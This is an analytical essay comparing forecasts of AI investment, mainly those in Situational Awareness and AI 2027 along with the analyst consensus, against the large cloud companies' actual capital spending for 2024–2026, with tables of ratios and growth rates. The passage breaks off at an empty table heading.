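Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated that AI would raise American productivity by only about 0.5 per cent in total over ten years. He took about 20 per cent of work tasks as exposed to AI and assumed that 23 per cent of those, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks, would be worth automating within the decade. He then applied average labour savings of 27 per cent to those tasks and made a deduction for tasks that are harder for AI to learn. The weakest input is the 23 per cent, which comes from a study of computer vision, whereas the companies were mostly buying chips for language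 models.

Joseph Briggs, a Goldman Sachs economist, put the gain at about 9 per cent. Two assumptions account for over 80 per cent of the gap between his estimate and Acemoglu's. Briggs expected AI to automate 25 per cent of all tasks, and he counted the new jobs and products that workers would move into, which Acemoglu left out. Briggs conceded that automating many of the tasks was not yet worth the cost and might not be within ten years.

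Jim Covello, head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs, asked what $1 trillion problem AI would solve. His team had found that AI could update the data in the team's company models faster than people, but at six times the cost. He doubted the cost would fall much, because Nvidia had no real competitor to force its prices down.

Kash Rangan, who covers software companies, replied with the example of a Sun Microsystems server that cost $64,000 in 1997. Within three years, cheaper chips and free software could do the same work for a fiftieth of the price. But Covello had used the same server to argue that even a steep fall in price might not be enough, because the internet had needed few such servers compared with the number of expensive chips that AI needs.

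They also disagreed about how long investors should wait. Eric Sheridan, who covers internet companies, noted that the Netscape browser appeared in the mid-1990s but returns on the internet build-out turned positive only in the late 2000s or early 2010s. He thought a slow payoff would not by itself end the boom, since most bubbles had ended when financing costs changed sharply or demand weakened.

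The sceptics expected about as much spending as the optimists did, and neither Covello nor Acemoglu forecast low capex for 2025. Covello said the "massive spend" would continue because competition and the fear of missing out left the big companies no choice. He advised investors to keep their shares in chipmakers. Acemoglu said an investment boom followed from basic economics, because companies were replacing labour with machines. He had no firm view on how much of the investment they would waste.

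### What the analysts expected

The low estimates came from analysts who routinely forecast each company's budget. In percentage terms, they were further off on growth than on total spending. If the five companies' spending had grown by 20 per cent in 2024, it would have totalled about $194 billion, and they spent 35 per cent more than that. Growth of 20 per cent in 2025 would have brought the total to $314 billion, and they spent 44 per cent more than that.

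Sources differ on how much growth was first forecast for 2024. Kindig (2026), in *AI Capex to Hit $1 Trillion*, reports early forecasts of about $200 billion, or 30 per cent growth, while Goldman Sachs gives roughly 20 per cent. They may be counting different companies or using different dates. Kindig runs an investment research firm and owns Nvidia shares, so she has an interest in high forecasts, but she and Goldman Sachs agree on the direction and rough size of the forecast errors.

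Forecasts had larger errors the further ahead they looked. Barton, in *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*, put the late-2025 consensus for 2026 capital spending at about $518 billion, 65 per cent above its level at the start of 2025, which implies a January 2025 consensus of about $314 billion.

| Date of the estimate | Consensus for 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 284 | Kindig |
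| January 2025 | 314 | Barton |
| October 2025 | 465 | Goldman Sachs |
| December 2025 | 527 | Goldman Sachs |
| August 2026 | 794 | Goldman Sachs |

The consensus estimate nearly tripled in two years. Even forecasters who knew that it tended to be too low did not fully correct for this. In December 2025, Goldman Sachs noted that the consensus had been too low two years in a row and suggested, based on past technology booms, that 2026 spending could exceed it by up to $200 billion. That would have brought the total to $727 billion, but the consensus estimate passed that figure within eight months.

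Forecasts for 2027 have also risen. *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (Barron's, 2026) compares the first consensus estimate for each company's fiscal 2027 with the estimate in August 2026. The average increase across the five companies is 183 per cent, against 33 per cent over the past decade. The estimate rose by 266 per cent for Alphabet, 262 for Oracle, 162 for Meta, 147 for Amazon and 78 for Microsoft. The 183 per cent figure is a simple average, so Oracle counts as much as Amazon although it spends far less.

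These revisions can't yet be called errors, because nobody knows what the companies will spend in fiscal 2027. The usual revision of 33 per cent means that analysts' initial forecasts for these companies were too low well before the AI boom, which made the underestimates much larger.

### Why the estimates trailed

Analysts get much of their information about future capex from the companies. In *Managerial Learning from Analyst Feedback to Voluntary Capex Guidance*, Bae, Biddle and Park (2022) studied American companies from 2009 to 2014 and found that analysts revised their capex forecasts in the direction of new guidance. Managers also adjusted their plans towards the analysts' forecasts, so if both groups started too low, neither would quickly correct the other.

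In February 2026, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta gave capital-spending guidance for the year with a combined midpoint of $505 billion, when analysts had expected $371 billion, by Kindig's count. Amazon alone planned to spend $200 billion, compared with a consensus forecast of about $147 billion, according to Futurum Group's *AI Capex 2026*. Within a week, analysts had raised their forecasts of Nvidia's revenue by about $90 billion.

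Staying close to company guidance is sensible for an individual analyst. UNSW BusinessThink's *How reputation affects the quality of analysts’ earnings forecasts* describes research in which analysts who relied less on guidance became less accurate, whatever their reputation. That research is about earnings, not capital spending, but an analyst who forecast $500 billion for 2026 in September 2024 would have had no company statement to support the figure.

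The companies' capex guidance was mostly too low during these years, as in the Meta and Oracle cases described earlier, but the reason is less clear. According to Carrier Management (2022), managers often set earnings guidance below what they privately expect, so that they have room for a bad quarter and analysts publish forecasts the company can beat. This motive applies less clearly to capex. Davidson, Du Pon and Ramasubramanian point out in *Don’t Get to the Point. Overprecision in Management Capital Expenditure Forecasts* that spending more than planned is neither good nor bad news in itself. A company might have found a profitable new project, or it might be spending more on a failing one.

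A more likely reason in this case is that investors disliked large budgets. Alphabet's shares fell 7 per cent the day after it raised its 2026 spending range in July, Barron's reports. A company whose investors react this way has some reason to announce spending in stages, as it signs contracts and secures chips. Demand and prices may also have surprised the companies. Amazon raised its 2026 spending figure by $20 billion to cover higher memory prices.

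Company guidance normally covers only the current year, and analysts tended to assume that spending growth would fade in later years. In August 2025, months before the companies published their 2026 guidance, analysts expected very small increases in spending, according to Morningstar's *A $400 Billion Bonanza*.

| | Rise in 2026 that analysts expected | Rise on current guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 7 | 52 |
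| Alphabet | 9 | 104–114 |
| Amazon | 9 | 85 |
| Meta | 25 | 63–73 |
| The four | 50 | 304–324 |

Some of the estimates may refer to fiscal years or leave out leases, but these differences cannot explain a sixfold gap. The four companies' spending had risen by $81 billion in 2024, and analysts expected it to rise by a further $115 billion in 2025 and then by less than half as much the year after. Nothing the companies were doing pointed to such a slowdown. In December, Goldman Sachs reported that analysts still expected quarterly growth to slow from 75 per cent to 25 per cent by the end of 2026. The four companies' growth in the third quarter of 2026 was 84 per cent.

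### What the sceptics have written since

In Goldman Sachs' *The AI Investment Boom* (2026), a podcast recorded in May, Covello said he had been wrong about consumers, who took up AI much faster than he expected. He had also predicted that the large cloud companies would cut capex if their shares lagged the market for long, but they raised it even though their shares did lag.

In his June 2024 interview he set a different condition, which has held up better. He said that he did not expect cuts until the economy weakened, and that experiments with poor returns would continue as long as profits stayed strong, which they have. He also guessed that investors might lose enthusiasm if important uses for AI did not become clearer within 12 to 18 months. Such uses did become clearer as chatbots and coding tools spread, so that prediction was never really tested.

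He is at least as sceptical about returns as before, because the companies have now spent far more and need more revenue to justify it. Record capex therefore does not refute his view. If $300 billion of data centres needed $600 billion of revenue, $750 billion of them need $1.5 trillion. Rising capex does show that executives either expect a return or fear being without the technology if a rival finds one. Covello thinks this fear explains a lot of the spending.

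He writes in Goldman Sachs' *Will the Corporate Investment in AI Pay Off?* (2026) that most businesses buying AI have yet to earn a return on it, while chipmakers collect record profits at their customers' expense. He calls that "unprecedented and unsustainable". Lichtenberg's *‘At some point you’ve got to make money’* (2026) cites the MIT research usually quoted on this point, in which 95 per cent of organisations reported no return on their AI pilots. The research covered trial projects and predates the rapid spread of coding agents at the end of 2025, so it is weak evidence about what businesses earn from AI now.

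*AI in 2026* (Cahn, 2025), published in December 2025, still put AI revenue at only tens of billions of dollars a year and predicted a "year of delays" in data-centre construction because suppliers had not expanded fast enough. The prediction was partly right. Late deliveries led Microsoft to lower its 2026 spending figure in October, but total spending still accelerated.

By July 2026 his tone had changed. In *AI's $1.5T Question* (dcahn, 2026), he added up the revenue required since ChatGPT's release and got about $3 trillion. But he also cited a rumoured run rate of $60 billion at Anthropic and said that AI coding had made the path to revenue clearer than when he began. That rate would bring one company's sales close to the roughly $75 billion he had generously allowed for the whole industry in 2023.

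Jessica Wachter, the finance professor whose spending figures appear above, draws a more confident conclusion from the same growth. She told Barron's that customers are clearly willing to pay OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent from the big cloud companies, and that the data centres already under construction carry about the usual risk of owning shares. Her argument is stronger for machines that customers already rent than for those that companies have ordered in the expectation that revenue will keep multiplying.

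A claim that spending will not pay off is hard to test without a date. Allison Nathan, who had interviewed Covello for the 2024 report, reminded him on the podcast that he had allowed 18 months to two years then and was now asking for two more years. He accepted the point and said that if people are still saying in mid-2028 that it is early, "then we might have a challenge".

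## Which spending should be compared with the forecasts

Analysts forecast the capital spending of named companies, so anyone can check their estimates against those companies' accounts. *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* forecast AI spending worldwide. That total doesn't appear in any set of accounts, and it only partly overlaps with the five companies' capital spending.

One way to check forecasts of world AI investment is to use the five companies' total capex and assume that their non-AI spending is about as large as everyone else's AI spending. Another is to subtract what the five spent before the boom, about $155 billion in 2022, and count the rest as AI spending. A third is to use an estimate of actual world AI investment, which has the right scope but depends on many more assumptions.

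### The forecasts on three measures

Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars. Each ratio is actual spending divided by forecast spending, so a ratio above 1 means the forecast was too low.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's forecast | 150 | 274 (filled in) | 500 |
| *AI 2027*'s forecast | 270 | 400 | 600 |
| **Five companies' total capex** | 262 | 452 | 815 |
| Ratio to Aschenbrenner | 1.75 | 1.65 | 1.63 |
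| Ratio to *AI 2027* | 0.97 | 1.13 | 1.36 |
| **Total capex minus $155 billion** | 107 | 297 | 660 |
| Ratio to Aschenbrenner | 0.71 | 1.08 | 1.32 |
| Ratio to *AI 2027* | 0.40 | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| **World AI investment** | 225 | 423 | 1,100 |
| Ratio to Aschenbrenner | 1.50 | 1.54 | 2.20 |
| Ratio to *AI 2027* | 0.83 | 1.06 | 1.83 |

The 2026 capex figure is the midpoint of company guidance. The world figures come from UBS for 2024 and 2025 and from Goldman Sachs for 2026, so part of the jump between 2025 and 2026 comes from switching banks. ANI's *Global AI spending to increase by 60% in 2025* reports that UBS expected spending to rise 60 per cent to $360 billion in 2025, which implies $225 billion for 2024. UBS later raised its 2025 estimate to $423 billion in *Robust fundamentals justify higher AI capex*. The 2026 world figure is Goldman Sachs' November estimate of $1.1 trillion, reported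 in EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026).

Both scenarios' forecasts for 2026 were too low on every measure. *AI 2027* was closer, as expected of a forecast published ten months later. Depending on the measure, actual spending was 1.3 to 2.2 times Aschenbrenner's figure and 1.1 to 1.8 times *AI 2027*'s.

For the earlier years, the choice of measure can even change whether a forecast was too high or too low. Aschenbrenner's $150 billion for 2024 was 43 per cent below the five companies' total capex but 40 per cent above the part that exceeded their 2022 spending of $155 billion. *AI 2027* was almost exactly right about total capex for 2024, but its figure was two and a half times the increase over 2022. Its 2025 forecast was too low on two measures and too high on the third.

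Vanguard's lower series changes the 2026 ratios only slightly. They would be 1.55 for Aschenbrenner and 1.30 for *AI 2027* on total capex, and 1.24 and 1.04 after subtracting $155 billion. On the second measure, Aschenbrenner's 2025 ratio would drop from 1.08 to 0.95, so his forecast for that year was about right, but the data cannot show whether it was too low or too high.

### Growth rate and starting level

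Aschenbrenner's path from 2024 to 2026 rises by 1.83x a year, and the five companies' total capex rose by almost the same rate.

| | Growth per year, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's forecast | 1.83x |
| *AI 2027*'s forecast | 1.49x |
| Five companies' total capex | 1.76x |
| The same, on Vanguard's series | 1.80x |
| Total capex minus $155 billion | 2.48x |
| World AI investment, UBS figures only | 1.91x |

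On total capex, his error was therefore in the starting level. If he had started from the $262 billion that the five companies spent in 2024 and applied his growth rate, he would have forecast $873 billion for 2026, only 7 per cent above current guidance. *AI 2027* started at the right level but assumed growth that was too slow. From the same starting point, it would have forecast $582 billion for 2026.

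Aschenbrenner's $150 billion was a forecast of AI spending, not total capex. He expected the four largest companies alone to spend at least $180 billion in 2024, some of it on things other than AI. Much of the gap between his forecast and the companies' reported spending comes from comparing AI spending with total capex.

Total capex grew at close to the rate he forecast, but if AI's share of it rose, AI spending grew faster than the total, and so probably faster than his forecast. Judging by the UBS figures, it was only slightly faster. The 2.48x in the table exaggerates the difference, because subtracting a fixed sum from a growing total makes the remainder grow faster, especially when the total is still small. *AI 2027* forecast a lower growth rate than occurred in any of these series.

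### How much of the capex is for AI

Subtracting $155 billion from the five companies' capex each year implies that AI made up 41 per cent of it in 2024, 66 per cent in 2025 and 81 per cent in 2026. Goldman Sachs makes the same kind of subtraction because its equity analysts believe that nearly all of the increase since 2022 has gone to AI. The resulting estimates could be wrong because some of the 2022 spending was already for AI, and because the companies' other spending may have changed since then.

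Non-AI capital spending probably fell in 2024. Aschenbrenner wrote in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* that the big companies were cutting other projects to shift money to AI. If a company cancels a $10 billion warehouse programme and buys $10 billion of AI servers instead, its total capital spending does not change, so subtracting its earlier spending from the total misses all of the new AI spending.

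The estimates of server purchases that Dean used allow a rough check of the subtraction. By those estimates, the four largest companies spent $100 billion on AI servers in 2024. Servers are only part of the cost of a data centre. In Dean's figures for that year, equipment made up 74 per cent of the total. *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum 2026), an analysis for Goldman Sachs, gives about 65 per cent for 2026. At those proportions, the four companies spent about $135–155 billion on AI in 2024, well above the $107 billion that the subtraction gives for all five. The four companies' other spending would then have been about $95–115 billion, compared with roughly $150 billion in 2022.

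The five companies owned around two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity in 2024, so spending of $135–155 billion by four of them suggests a world total of roughly $200–230 billion. UBS's figure of $225 billion is within that range. Aschenbrenner's $150 billion for 2024 was probably too low, and the apparent overestimate comes from the fixed base. *AI 2027*'s $270 billion was probably about a fifth too high, though the $230 billion in one of Dean's footnotes is very close.

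By 2026 the same subtraction may overstate AI spending. According to Fitzgerald, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion of capex in the third quarter. (He gives the share as over 73 per cent, but his dollar figures give 65 per cent.) The other $27.6 billion went to the rest of Amazon, including its warehouses and satellites. In 2022 the whole company, including AWS, spent about $16 billion a quarter, so spending outside AWS has grown by at least $11 billion a quarter. Most of that growth is unlikely to be for AI data centres.

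Lightwave's *Hyperscaler data center capex jumped 57% in 2025 as AI deployments accelerated* puts the four companies' spending on data centres of all kinds at over $340 billion in 2025, or about 82 per cent of their total capex. Even that figure may be too high, because it counts $125 billion for Amazon, nearly all of the company's capex that year, as data-centre spending.

Some of the money spent on equipment inside the data centres also goes to ordinary machines. Dell'Oro Group (2026), a firm that tracks data-centre equipment, attributes part of the 2025 growth to general-purpose servers and storage. In the second quarter of 2026, manufacturers earned $166.3 billion from servers worldwide, of which $87.4 billion came from servers with graphics processors, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026, *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3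 Billion*). Some of the remaining revenue is also related to AI. It may include machines built around other kinds of AI chip, and AI agents need ordinary servers to run the programs they use. Whether a company should count those ordinary servers as AI investment depends on the definition.

Nobody knows exactly how much of the five companies' capex goes to AI, but we can calculate the largest share that would keep the world's AI spending within each forecast. Suppose the five account for 71 per cent of that spending, the same as Epoch AI's estimate of their share of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. To stay within Aschenbrenner's $500 billion for 2026, they could spend at most $355 billion on AI, or 44 per cent of their capex. For *AI 2027*'s $600 billion, the limit is $426 billion, or 52 per cent.

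An AI share that low is hard to believe for 2026. AI servers alone, excluding buildings, were already about 40 per cent of the four companies' capex in 2024, and most of the increase since then has been for AI. Alphabet told investors that the vast majority of its third-quarter capex went into technical infrastructure to support AI. The 71 per cent is less certain because it is a share of capacity, which may differ from the share of spending. Google's own chips, for example, cost less per unit of computing than Nvidia's. However, a somewhat different percentage would not make either forecast accurate.

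The same calculation is less conclusive for 2025. *AI 2027*'s forecast of $400 billion would be exactly right if AI made up 63 per cent of the five companies' capex that year. The subtraction puts AI's share at 66 per cent, but neither percentage is accurate to within three points, so the difference doesn't show whether the forecast was too high or too low.

### How Goldman Sachs estimates world AI investment

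Goldman Sachs starts with the consensus capex forecast for the large American cloud companies, which was $794 billion for 2026 at the time of its August report, and subtracts their 2022 spending. It then adds planned capex at other American companies on its lists of AI-related stocks, at private companies whose plans the press has reported, and at foreign companies. It counts all of the private companies' capex as AI spending. For the foreign companies and the American ones less directly involved in AI, it counts only capex above the 2022 level.

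Bu (卜) reports the result as $1.019 trillion in *8000亿资本开支不是顶？*, a Chinese news account of the report. Subtracting $155 billion from $794 billion leaves about $640 billion, so all the other companies together must account for around $380 billion, or somewhat more if the bank also removed some of the cloud companies' leases.

Goldman Sachs based its American total on the announced locations of building projects. Bu reports that about 70 per cent of the large cloud companies' capex goes to projects in the United States, 15 per cent to Asia and 9 per cent to Europe. Seventy per cent of $640 billion is about $450 billion, so other companies would account for the remaining $130 billion of the bank's $581 billion American total. This implies that other companies spend roughly $250 billion outside the United States.

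The bank acknowledges that some of its assumptions are hard to verify, so it made two further estimates. One compares actual and currently expected gross profits at listed companies that supply the AI build-out with what analysts projected in 2022, and finds a total excess of $1.06 trillion. Using profits instead of sales avoids counting a chip twice, once when Nvidia sells it and again when a server manufacturer sells the machine containing it.

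The other estimate starts with official American statistics. By May 2026, investment in AI-related hardware was running at about $463 billion a year above its 2022 level, and AI-related research and intellectual property added about $100 billion. The bank then estimated spending in other countries from trade data and the relationship between American imports and investment. The worldwide total is $1.002 trillion.

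The three results are within 6 per cent of each other, but the methods are not fully independent. All of them measure growth since 2022, so an error in that starting point would affect every result. The official statistics also include research and intellectual property, which a data-centre forecast would leave out. Without the $100 billion, the American figure would be about a fifth lower than the bank's main estimate.

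The bank's cumulative estimate provides some support for the UBS figures in the first table. Averaging its methods, the bank estimates that AI investment from 2022 to the end of 2026 will total $1.8 trillion. About $1.03 trillion of that falls in 2026, which leaves about $770 billion for the earlier years. UBS's figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to $648 billion, which would leave roughly $120 billion for 2023, close to Dean's estimate of $110 billion.

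A larger American figure appeared in November. Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expected AI-related spending on hardware and intellectual property to exceed $900 billion by the end of 2026. This is an annualised rate for the end of the year, when spending is highest, not the year's total. It may also include spending that the August estimate removed by subtracting the 2022 level. Comparing it with either scenario's figure for 2026 would make the forecast look worse than it was.

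### A world total for data centres only

Goldman Sachs' world figure of $1.1 trillion may cover more than the scenarios forecast, because some of it is probably for chip factories. Goldman Sachs assumes that the big Chinese and Korean companies involved in AI invest outside the United States, and the best-known Korean one, SK Hynix, makes memory chips. *AI 2027*'s totals cover AI data centres, and Aschenbrenner discusses the cost of chip factories separately from his yearly investment figures.

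Dell'Oro Group's estimate supports the same conclusion. In June it expected world capital spending on all data centres, not just those for AI, to exceed $1 trillion in 2026, according to Converge Digest's *Dell’Oro*. Unless the final figure is far above that, AI data centres alone cannot account for $1.1 trillion.

Other estimates of AI investment in 2026 are lower. investingLive (2026) reports that UBS forecast $820 billion in June, apparently for the same worldwide measure as the bank's earlier figures. Lee and Greenbaum get $765 billion from analysts' projections of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. They assume that Nvidia receives 75 per cent of spending on computing equipment, then add $15 million a megawatt for buildings and $2.5 million a megawatt for new power supply. Dividing the five companies' capex above its 2022 level by their 71 per cent share of capacity gives $930 billion.

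| Estimate for 2026 | Billions of dollars | Ratio to Aschenbrenner | Ratio to *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Greenbaum | 765 | 1.53 | 1.28 |
| UBS, June | 820 | 1.64 | 1.37 |
| Scaled up from the five companies | 930 | 1.86 | 1.55 |
| Goldman Sachs, August | 1,019 | 2.04 | 1.70 |
| Goldman Sachs, November | 1,100 | 2.20 | 1.83 |

Lee and Greenbaum used projections from early March, before several companies raised their spending plans, so $765 billion is probably too low. Spending on data centres alone seems more likely to be $800–950 billion than $1.1 trillion. That would be 1.6 to 1.9 times Aschenbrenner's forecast and 1.3 to 1.6 times *AI 2027*'s.

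Lee and Greenbaum's estimate also helps show where *AI 2027* went wrong. Goldman Sachs splits their $765 billion into $494 billion for computing equipment, $232 billion for data centres and $39 billion for power. Dean's chip quantities and unit costs give almost the same amount for equipment in 2026, $500 billion, but his total leaves only $100 billion for everything else, compared with $271 billion in Lee and Greenbaum's estimate. Even without this comparison, Dean's allowance for buildings and power looked too small, because his own figures imply a total of about $760 billion for 2026 at his 2025 rate.

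The market-research firm IDC (2026) publishes figures for AI servers and storage that are close in scope to Dean's equipment costs, although his also include networking.

| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's equipment spending | 200 | 275 | 500 |
| IDC's AI servers and storage | 153 | 318 | 487 (forecast) |
| Ratio | 0.77 | 1.16 | 0.97 |

IDC made its 2026 forecast in April, and it may also prove low. On equipment alone, *AI 2027* was about 31 per cent too high for 2024 and 14 per cent too low for 2025, and it looks close for 2026. Aschenbrenner gave no separate figure for equipment, so his forecast can't be tested in the same way.

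### Leases and building work on other companies' accounts

If a developer spends $1 billion on a data centre and Microsoft rents it under a finance lease, the developer records $1 billion of capex and Microsoft's capex also rises by about the value of the lease. A world total that includes the developer therefore counts the building twice, although a total for only the five companies counts it once. Goldman Sachs leaves out finance leases where it can for this reason, but warns that some double-counting may remain because certain companies do not report leases separately from purchases.

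Leases matter less for the five-company total. Microsoft's and Amazon's leases came to about $32 billion in 2025, or 7 per cent of the $452 billion total. Without them, the total would be 1.53 times Aschenbrenner's figure for that year and 1.05 times the figure in *AI 2027*.

Epoch AI counts leases more broadly than Meta, which includes only its lease repayments. Epoch adds the value of all new finance leases to each company's cash purchases, taking both from the companies' filings. *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* uses this method and puts the five companies' 2025 spending at nearly $500 billion. That would be about 1.8 times Aschenbrenner's figure and 1.25 times *AI 2027*'s.

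Company capex can also exclude construction done on a company's behalf. Fitzgerald describes two data-centre projects for Meta, in Louisiana and Texas, that are expected to cost $41 billion. Meta is to invest 20 per cent and begin leasing the sites in 2028 and 2029. Other investors are to provide the remaining $33 billion or so, which does not count as Meta's capex during construction. A world estimate should include this money if it covers those investors. If Meta later records the sites as finance leases, a broad count of its capex will include them too, several years after the construction.

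### Higher prices for the same machines

Component prices rose sharply in 2026, so some of the extra spending bought no extra equipment. Dell'Oro Group's *AI Infrastructure Buildouts and Memory Cost Inflation Drove Data Center Capex Higher* (2026) reports that higher memory and storage prices substantially raised server costs in the first quarter. Revenue from data-centre chips and components more than doubled from a year earlier, and ordinary memory contributed more of that growth than AI chips did, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *Data Centre IT Semiconductor Revenue Surges 116%*.

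Both scenarios forecast spending in dollars, so the comparison should include all spending on memory, even at high prices. But neither scenario predicted the memory shortage of 2026, so the forecasts may have been too low only because prices rose.

Goldman Sachs estimates from official data that cost inflation accounts for 8 per cent of the rise in American spending on AI hardware so far in 2026, Bu reports. The same share of the five companies' $363 billion increase in capex would be $29 billion. Amazon's budget suggests a larger effect. It added $20 billion for 2026 to cover higher memory prices, nearly a quarter of the rise in its spending from 2025 to 2026. If that proportion held for all five companies, higher prices would account for about $85 billion of their increase.

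| 2026 capex of the five companies | Total, billions of dollars | Ratios to Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* | Minus $155 billion | Ratios to Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment for prices | 815 | 1.63 and 1.36 | 660 | 1.32 and 1.10 |
| Goldman Sachs' 8 per cent | 786 | 1.57 and 1.31 | 631 | 1.26 and 1.05 |
| Amazon's proportion | 730 | 1.46 and 1.22 | 575 | 1.15 and 0.96 |

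Aschenbrenner's forecast is too low in every row. *AI 2027*'s forecast is slightly too high in one case, which combines the largest price adjustment with a measure that leaves out AI spending by companies other than the five. If those other companies account for 29 per cent of the world total, including them raises the $575 billion to about $810 billion, well above *AI 2027*'s $600 billion.

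## Whether the close match shows forecasting skill

Both scenarios were too low for 2026, but they were much closer than the analysts' consensus, which in September 2024 was only $284 billion for that year. That consensus was wrong by a factor of nearly three, so beating it is weak evidence of forecasting skill. A better test is whether the scenarios beat simple rules that anyone could have applied at the time.

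### What simple rules would have predicted

The rules below use Vanguard's series because it goes back to 2020. The rules predict the companies' total capex, while the scenarios predict worldwide AI investment, so growth from 2024 to 2026 (last column) is a fairer comparison than the dollar amounts.

| | Available from | 2026, billions of dollars | Growth, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the 2020–2023 trend | early 2024 | 245 | 1.4x |
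| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | 500 | 3.3x |
| Add 20 per cent a year to 2024 | early 2025 | 347 | 1.4x |
| Repeat the growth that companies planned for 2025 | early 2025 | 483 | 2.0x |
| Repeat the growth from 2023 to 2024 | early 2025 | 590 | 2.4x |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 600 | 2.2x |
| **Vanguard's series** | | 777 | 3.2x |

The fourth row uses the figures in Dean's supplement. The four largest companies planned to spend $320 billion in 2025, up 42 per cent from $226 billion in 2024.

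Aschenbrenner's forecast of 83 per cent growth a year was closer to actual spending than the trend of about 17 per cent a year implied by the latest full-year accounts available to him. That trend is an easy benchmark to beat, though, because one quarter's results for 2024 were already out when he published. A harder benchmark starts from his expectation that the four largest companies would spend $50–100 billion more in 2024 than in 2023. Taking the midpoint and repeating that growth rate for two more years gives total capex of $506 billion in 2026, or 2.2 times the 2024 figure. His forecast of 3.3 times was still much closer to the actual increase.

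*AI 2027* does less well. Its $600 billion forecast is within 2 per cent of the figure given by assuming that the previous year's growth would continue. On the five-company series with leases, the same assumption gives $685 billion, which is closer than the *AI 2027* forecast to the $815 billion now expected.

However, it is easy to pick a rule that fits in hindsight, and this one has a poor record. Applied to growth from 2020 to 2021, it predicts $239 billion for 2023, when the companies spent $154 billion. Applied a year later, it predicts $234 billion for 2024, very close to the actual $241 billion. Applied to the small dip in 2023, it predicts $144 billion for 2025, about a third of what the companies spent. Nobody in April 2025 had much reason to trust it. Dean's method is more convincing because he took his growth rate from the suppliers' plans for packaging and memory, but his total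 for 2026 was no more accurate than the rule's.

### What each writer already knew

For each writer, 2026 is the only full year so far that they forecast before the companies had announced their budgets, so neither has had many chances to be wrong. Aschenbrenner's $274 billion for 2025 is interpolated from his figures for 2024 and 2026, so it can't count as a separate success.

The yearly figures are also linked. Nearly all of Aschenbrenner's path follows from a starting level and a growth rate, so a single choice of growth rate can make several years look right or wrong together. Dean's path has more inputs, but they also carry over from one year to the next.

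Aschenbrenner's prediction that Nvidia's revenue would exceed $200 billion in 2025 is a separate test of forecasting skill. It has a clear threshold, and analysts had forecast much lower revenue. By June 2025, Cahn was assuming in his calculations that Nvidia would be selling AI chips at a rate of about $210 billion a year within months. Aschenbrenner's prediction was at least close, while the analysts' forecast was far too low.

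### Skill, luck and a habit of guessing high

The best argument for skill is that both writers trusted a trend professionals discounted, the growth in computing power used for the largest training runs. That growth had continued even when the companies' total capex was flat. Aschenbrenner gave it more weight than recent budgets and explained why money, power and chip factories would not stop it before 2027.

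Many professional forecasters still expected lower spending after the 2024 results. TechRadar reported a forecast that worldwide data-centre investment would total $2.9 trillion through 2028, including more than $900 billion in 2028 alone. Dell'Oro Group now expects data-centre spending to pass $1 trillion in 2026.

Neither scenario gives probabilities for its spending figures, so nobody can tell whether an error of 30 or 60 per cent was larger than its writer expected. If Aschenbrenner had given a range of $400–600 billion for 2026, he would have been wrong, while a range of $250 billion to $1 trillion would probably have been right but much less useful. He gave only one range, for 2024, and the true figure was probably a little above it.

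Both writers also thought that AGI might be only a few years away, and anyone who believes that will tend to forecast a lot of investment. Someone who habitually guesses high can look skilful during a boom, but would have looked wrong in 2023, when spending fell. One boom is not enough to show whether the close match came from skill or from a tendency to guess high.

A survey analysed by Epoch AI gives some evidence on whether optimism about AI makes forecasts more accurate. It asked 421 people the same questions in advance about where AI would stand at the end of 2025, so nobody could pick out the successful forecasts later. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Even so, the respondents' median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, compared with an actual figure of $30.4 billion.

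Part of that error came from the survey, which gave people an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Tripling the correct figure still gives only $19.2 billion, so a better starting figure would not have closed the gap. On AI test scores, people who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest. Believing in rapid progress was not enough to forecast financial figures accurately, which makes Aschenbrenner's growth-rate forecast a little more impressive. But revenue is easier to underestimate than capex, because companies announce their capex plans.

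### Which scenarios get checked

Choosing which forecasts to check after the results are known can make luck look like skill. Suppose ten writers each have an independent 20 per cent chance of landing near the right figure by luck. The chance that at least one does so is 89 per cent, but the chance that two writers named in advance both do so is only 4 per cent.

*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* are somewhere between those cases. Both became famous before anyone could check their figures for 2026, so their fame did not come from being right about that year. But people would probably be less interested in comparing them with company accounts if spending had collapsed in 2025. Both also used much of the same evidence, including Nvidia's sales and TSMC's capacity, so their successes are not independent.

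The comparison also leaves out everyone who gave no total. Laine's story and CFG's scenarios, for example, contain no figure that could have turned out wrong. Someone who expected AI investment to stall would have had less reason to write a detailed scenario about advanced AI, so high spending forecasts were probably more common among the people who wrote one than among forecasters in general.

### How far ahead of schedule spending is

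When spending grows this fast, a forecast can miss by a large dollar amount and still be only slightly early or late, so the pace multiplier is also worth calculating.

*AI 2027* puts spending at $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. If spending grows steadily between those points, it reaches $815 billion about seven months after the 2026 point. Actual spending is therefore about seven months ahead of the scenario on total capex, or six months on Vanguard's series. In 2024 the two were almost level, at $262 billion and $270 billion, so the companies have covered about 2.6 years of the scenario's path in two years, a pace multiplier of 1.3.

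The table gives the same calculation for other measures. A minus sign means that actual spending was behind the scenario.

| | Months ahead of *AI 2027*, 2024 and 2026 | Pace | Months ahead of Aschenbrenner, 2024 and 2026 | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
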